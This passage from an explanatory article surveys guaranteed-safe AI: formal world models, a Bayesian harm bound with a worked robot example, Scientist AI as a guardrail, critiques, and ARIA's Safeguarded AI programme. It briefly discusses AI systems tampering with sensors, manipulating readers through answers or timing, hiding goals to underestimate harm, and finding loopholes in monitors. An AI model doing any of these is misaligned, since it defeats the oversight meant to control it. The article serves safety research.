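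One system can combine several levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this is possible for whole economies or ecosystems. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a human-readable program.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, which allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. On the ledge, a model that puts the slip rate at 0.01 is precise but false. If the model instead says only that the rate is at most 0.05, which is true, the verifier computes a probability of a fall of up to 0.143 and rejects the short route.

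The same idea can apply to people. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the car is safe in every case. The drawback is that the car must drive more cautiously. If the list includes stepping into the road at any moment, the car has to crawl past every pedestrian.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

A verifier can consider many possible models at once instead of relying on one audited model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with a set of theories of the world and assumes that one of them is correct. Nobody knows which one, but the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. Applying this bound to every theory would block almost every action, so the method drops theories that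 the data has made implausible.

A theory is a complete rule for how the data arises, such as a transition model. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Its posterior, which is its probability given the data, is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory assigns to the data. For example, if three slip rates are equally likely at first and the robot's log shows one slip in 100 steps, the posterior of each rate is proportional to the probability of that log under that rate.

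| Slip rate | Prior | Posterior | Probability of a fall on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.840 | 0.030 |
| 0.04 (true) | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.115 |
| 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.271 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the posterior, is 0.044. A planner that used this average would accept the short route, even though its true risk is more than twice the limit.

The cautious method ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps the first two slip rates, uses the higher of their two probabilities of a fall, 0.115, and rejects the route. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it keeps only the first slip rate and accepts the route.

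The theorem gives a condition for choosing $\alpha$. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior and $I_\alpha$ the set of theories kept. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

for every proposed action and situation $x$ and at every time. In the example, $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0167, so 0.01 is small enough.

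The proof follows $W$, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. A new observation $z$ multiplies $W$ by $\bar P(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, where $\bar P$ is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. The real outcomes occur with probabilities $P_{\tau^*}(z)$, so the average factor is

$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} \;\le\; 1.$$

A positive quantity that never grows on average has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. It then stays above $\alpha$, so the true theory stays in the set and the maximum is at least the true probability of harm.

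The data does not have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes. But the theorem requires a finite or countable list of theories, exact posteriors, and a true theory with positive prior probability. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires a lower bound on that prior. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's description, a true theory of 100 bits requires an $\alpha$ below about $4\times10^{-32}$ for $\delta = 0.05$. The set then keeps almost every theory that the data has not ruled out, including very pessimistic ones.

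### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory has a prior of zero, the bound can fail no matter how much data is collected. Suppose the prior includes only slip rates of 0.001 and 0.01, but the true rate is 0.04. As data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on 0.01, the closer of the two, and the method certifies the short route at 0.030.

Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin where the only theories considered are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount, such as 60% to 40%. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and the other. If heads counted as harm, the bound would sometimes be 40%, below the true 50%.

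The guarantee thus depends on a positive prior on the truth, much as guarantees in control depend on calibrated error bounds. If a floor has one unknown slip rate, engineers can include a fine grid of rates, one of which will be nearly right. But the list of hypotheses for a system that acts among people would have to include a correct theory of everything relevant to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations.

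They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ needs an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, a small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. A large $\alpha$ led to frequent explosions, and intermediate values performed much like the simple average. Even a filter that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a risk of up to 0.1 per action, because small risks accumulate over a game of up to 25 actions.

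The data can also leave it unclear what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it. Both fit the data equally well until the sensor fails. With a small enough $\alpha$, the method probably keeps both theories. It can then block an initial attempt to tamper with the sensor if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

### Scientist AI

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for any large set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities under those theories. The system has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action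 causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Its training objective has a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to get closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power.

A network can still be wrong after finite training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that these patterns are rare among the networks from which training starts and that training does not directly reward them. The argument addresses hidden goals inside the predictor, but a predictor without such goals can still underestimate the danger of a wet floor if its data includes no wet floors.

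### The dispute over people and open environments

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the design of its onboard software but not the landing itself. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but replies that a sound over-approximation is enough.

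Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson holds that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole body molecule by molecule. Ammann answers that, for a guarantee, it would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rule out any pair that lets the virus enter. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes that DNA synthesis machines make only sequences that a safety board has approved.

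The proponents' best argument is that narrowing the question in this way replaces a model of the body with something specialists can inspect. But each version depends on a judgement that the proof does not cover. A sequence that codes for a toxin could pass a test for viral entry, and Omohundro's board still has to decide what is safe.

Human behaviour is harder to narrow down. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, given that an AI system might manipulate the people who read its answers. Her article suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most useful questions have many acceptable answers. Choosing among 1,024 equally good delivery schedules, for example, conveys up to ten bits. Another reader noted that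 nobody knows how many bits are safe, and that the time the system takes to answer could also carry information.

Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not claim that it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape and declined to be a co-author, objects that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In her article, Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage any AI could do. That is a real benefit, but a certificate for a power grid's controller does not cover an AI system that acts elsewhere.

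Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not follow for models that people can audit, and they also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. Verification is also harder than attack, because a verifier's model must be right about every plan the verifier approves, while an attacker's must be right about only one.

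The last point matters because a capable planner will tend to find the plans where the model is wrong. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich says that safety in an open world would require "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". The unsolved problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to keep an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

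Ammann would add a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a cautious backup when they differ. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee. That is overstated, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. However, a monitor needs time to react, and there was none in the case of the robot on the wet floor.

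### What the Safeguarded AI programme has funded

The largest attempt to build such systems is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

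Dalrymple then cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

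Ammann took over from Dalrymple as the programme's director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled strand to software tools for modelling and proof. The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead.

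Formal proof has its best record in software. The thesis cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The domain is narrow, and such proofs assume that the hardware behaves as specified. The work was also slow, because the effort required grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of the proving.

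ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The page describes work in progress and no finished system with a certificate. ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI and the politics around it, not because attempts to model physical systems had failed, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But it moves the programme towards problems that need less of a world model, and leaves the disputed claim about open environments largely untested.

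One surviving project, SAILS, comes closer to testing it. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with industrial partners on tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. Any guarantee for such a tool will depend on how the model represents the decisions of suppliers, hauliers and hospitals.
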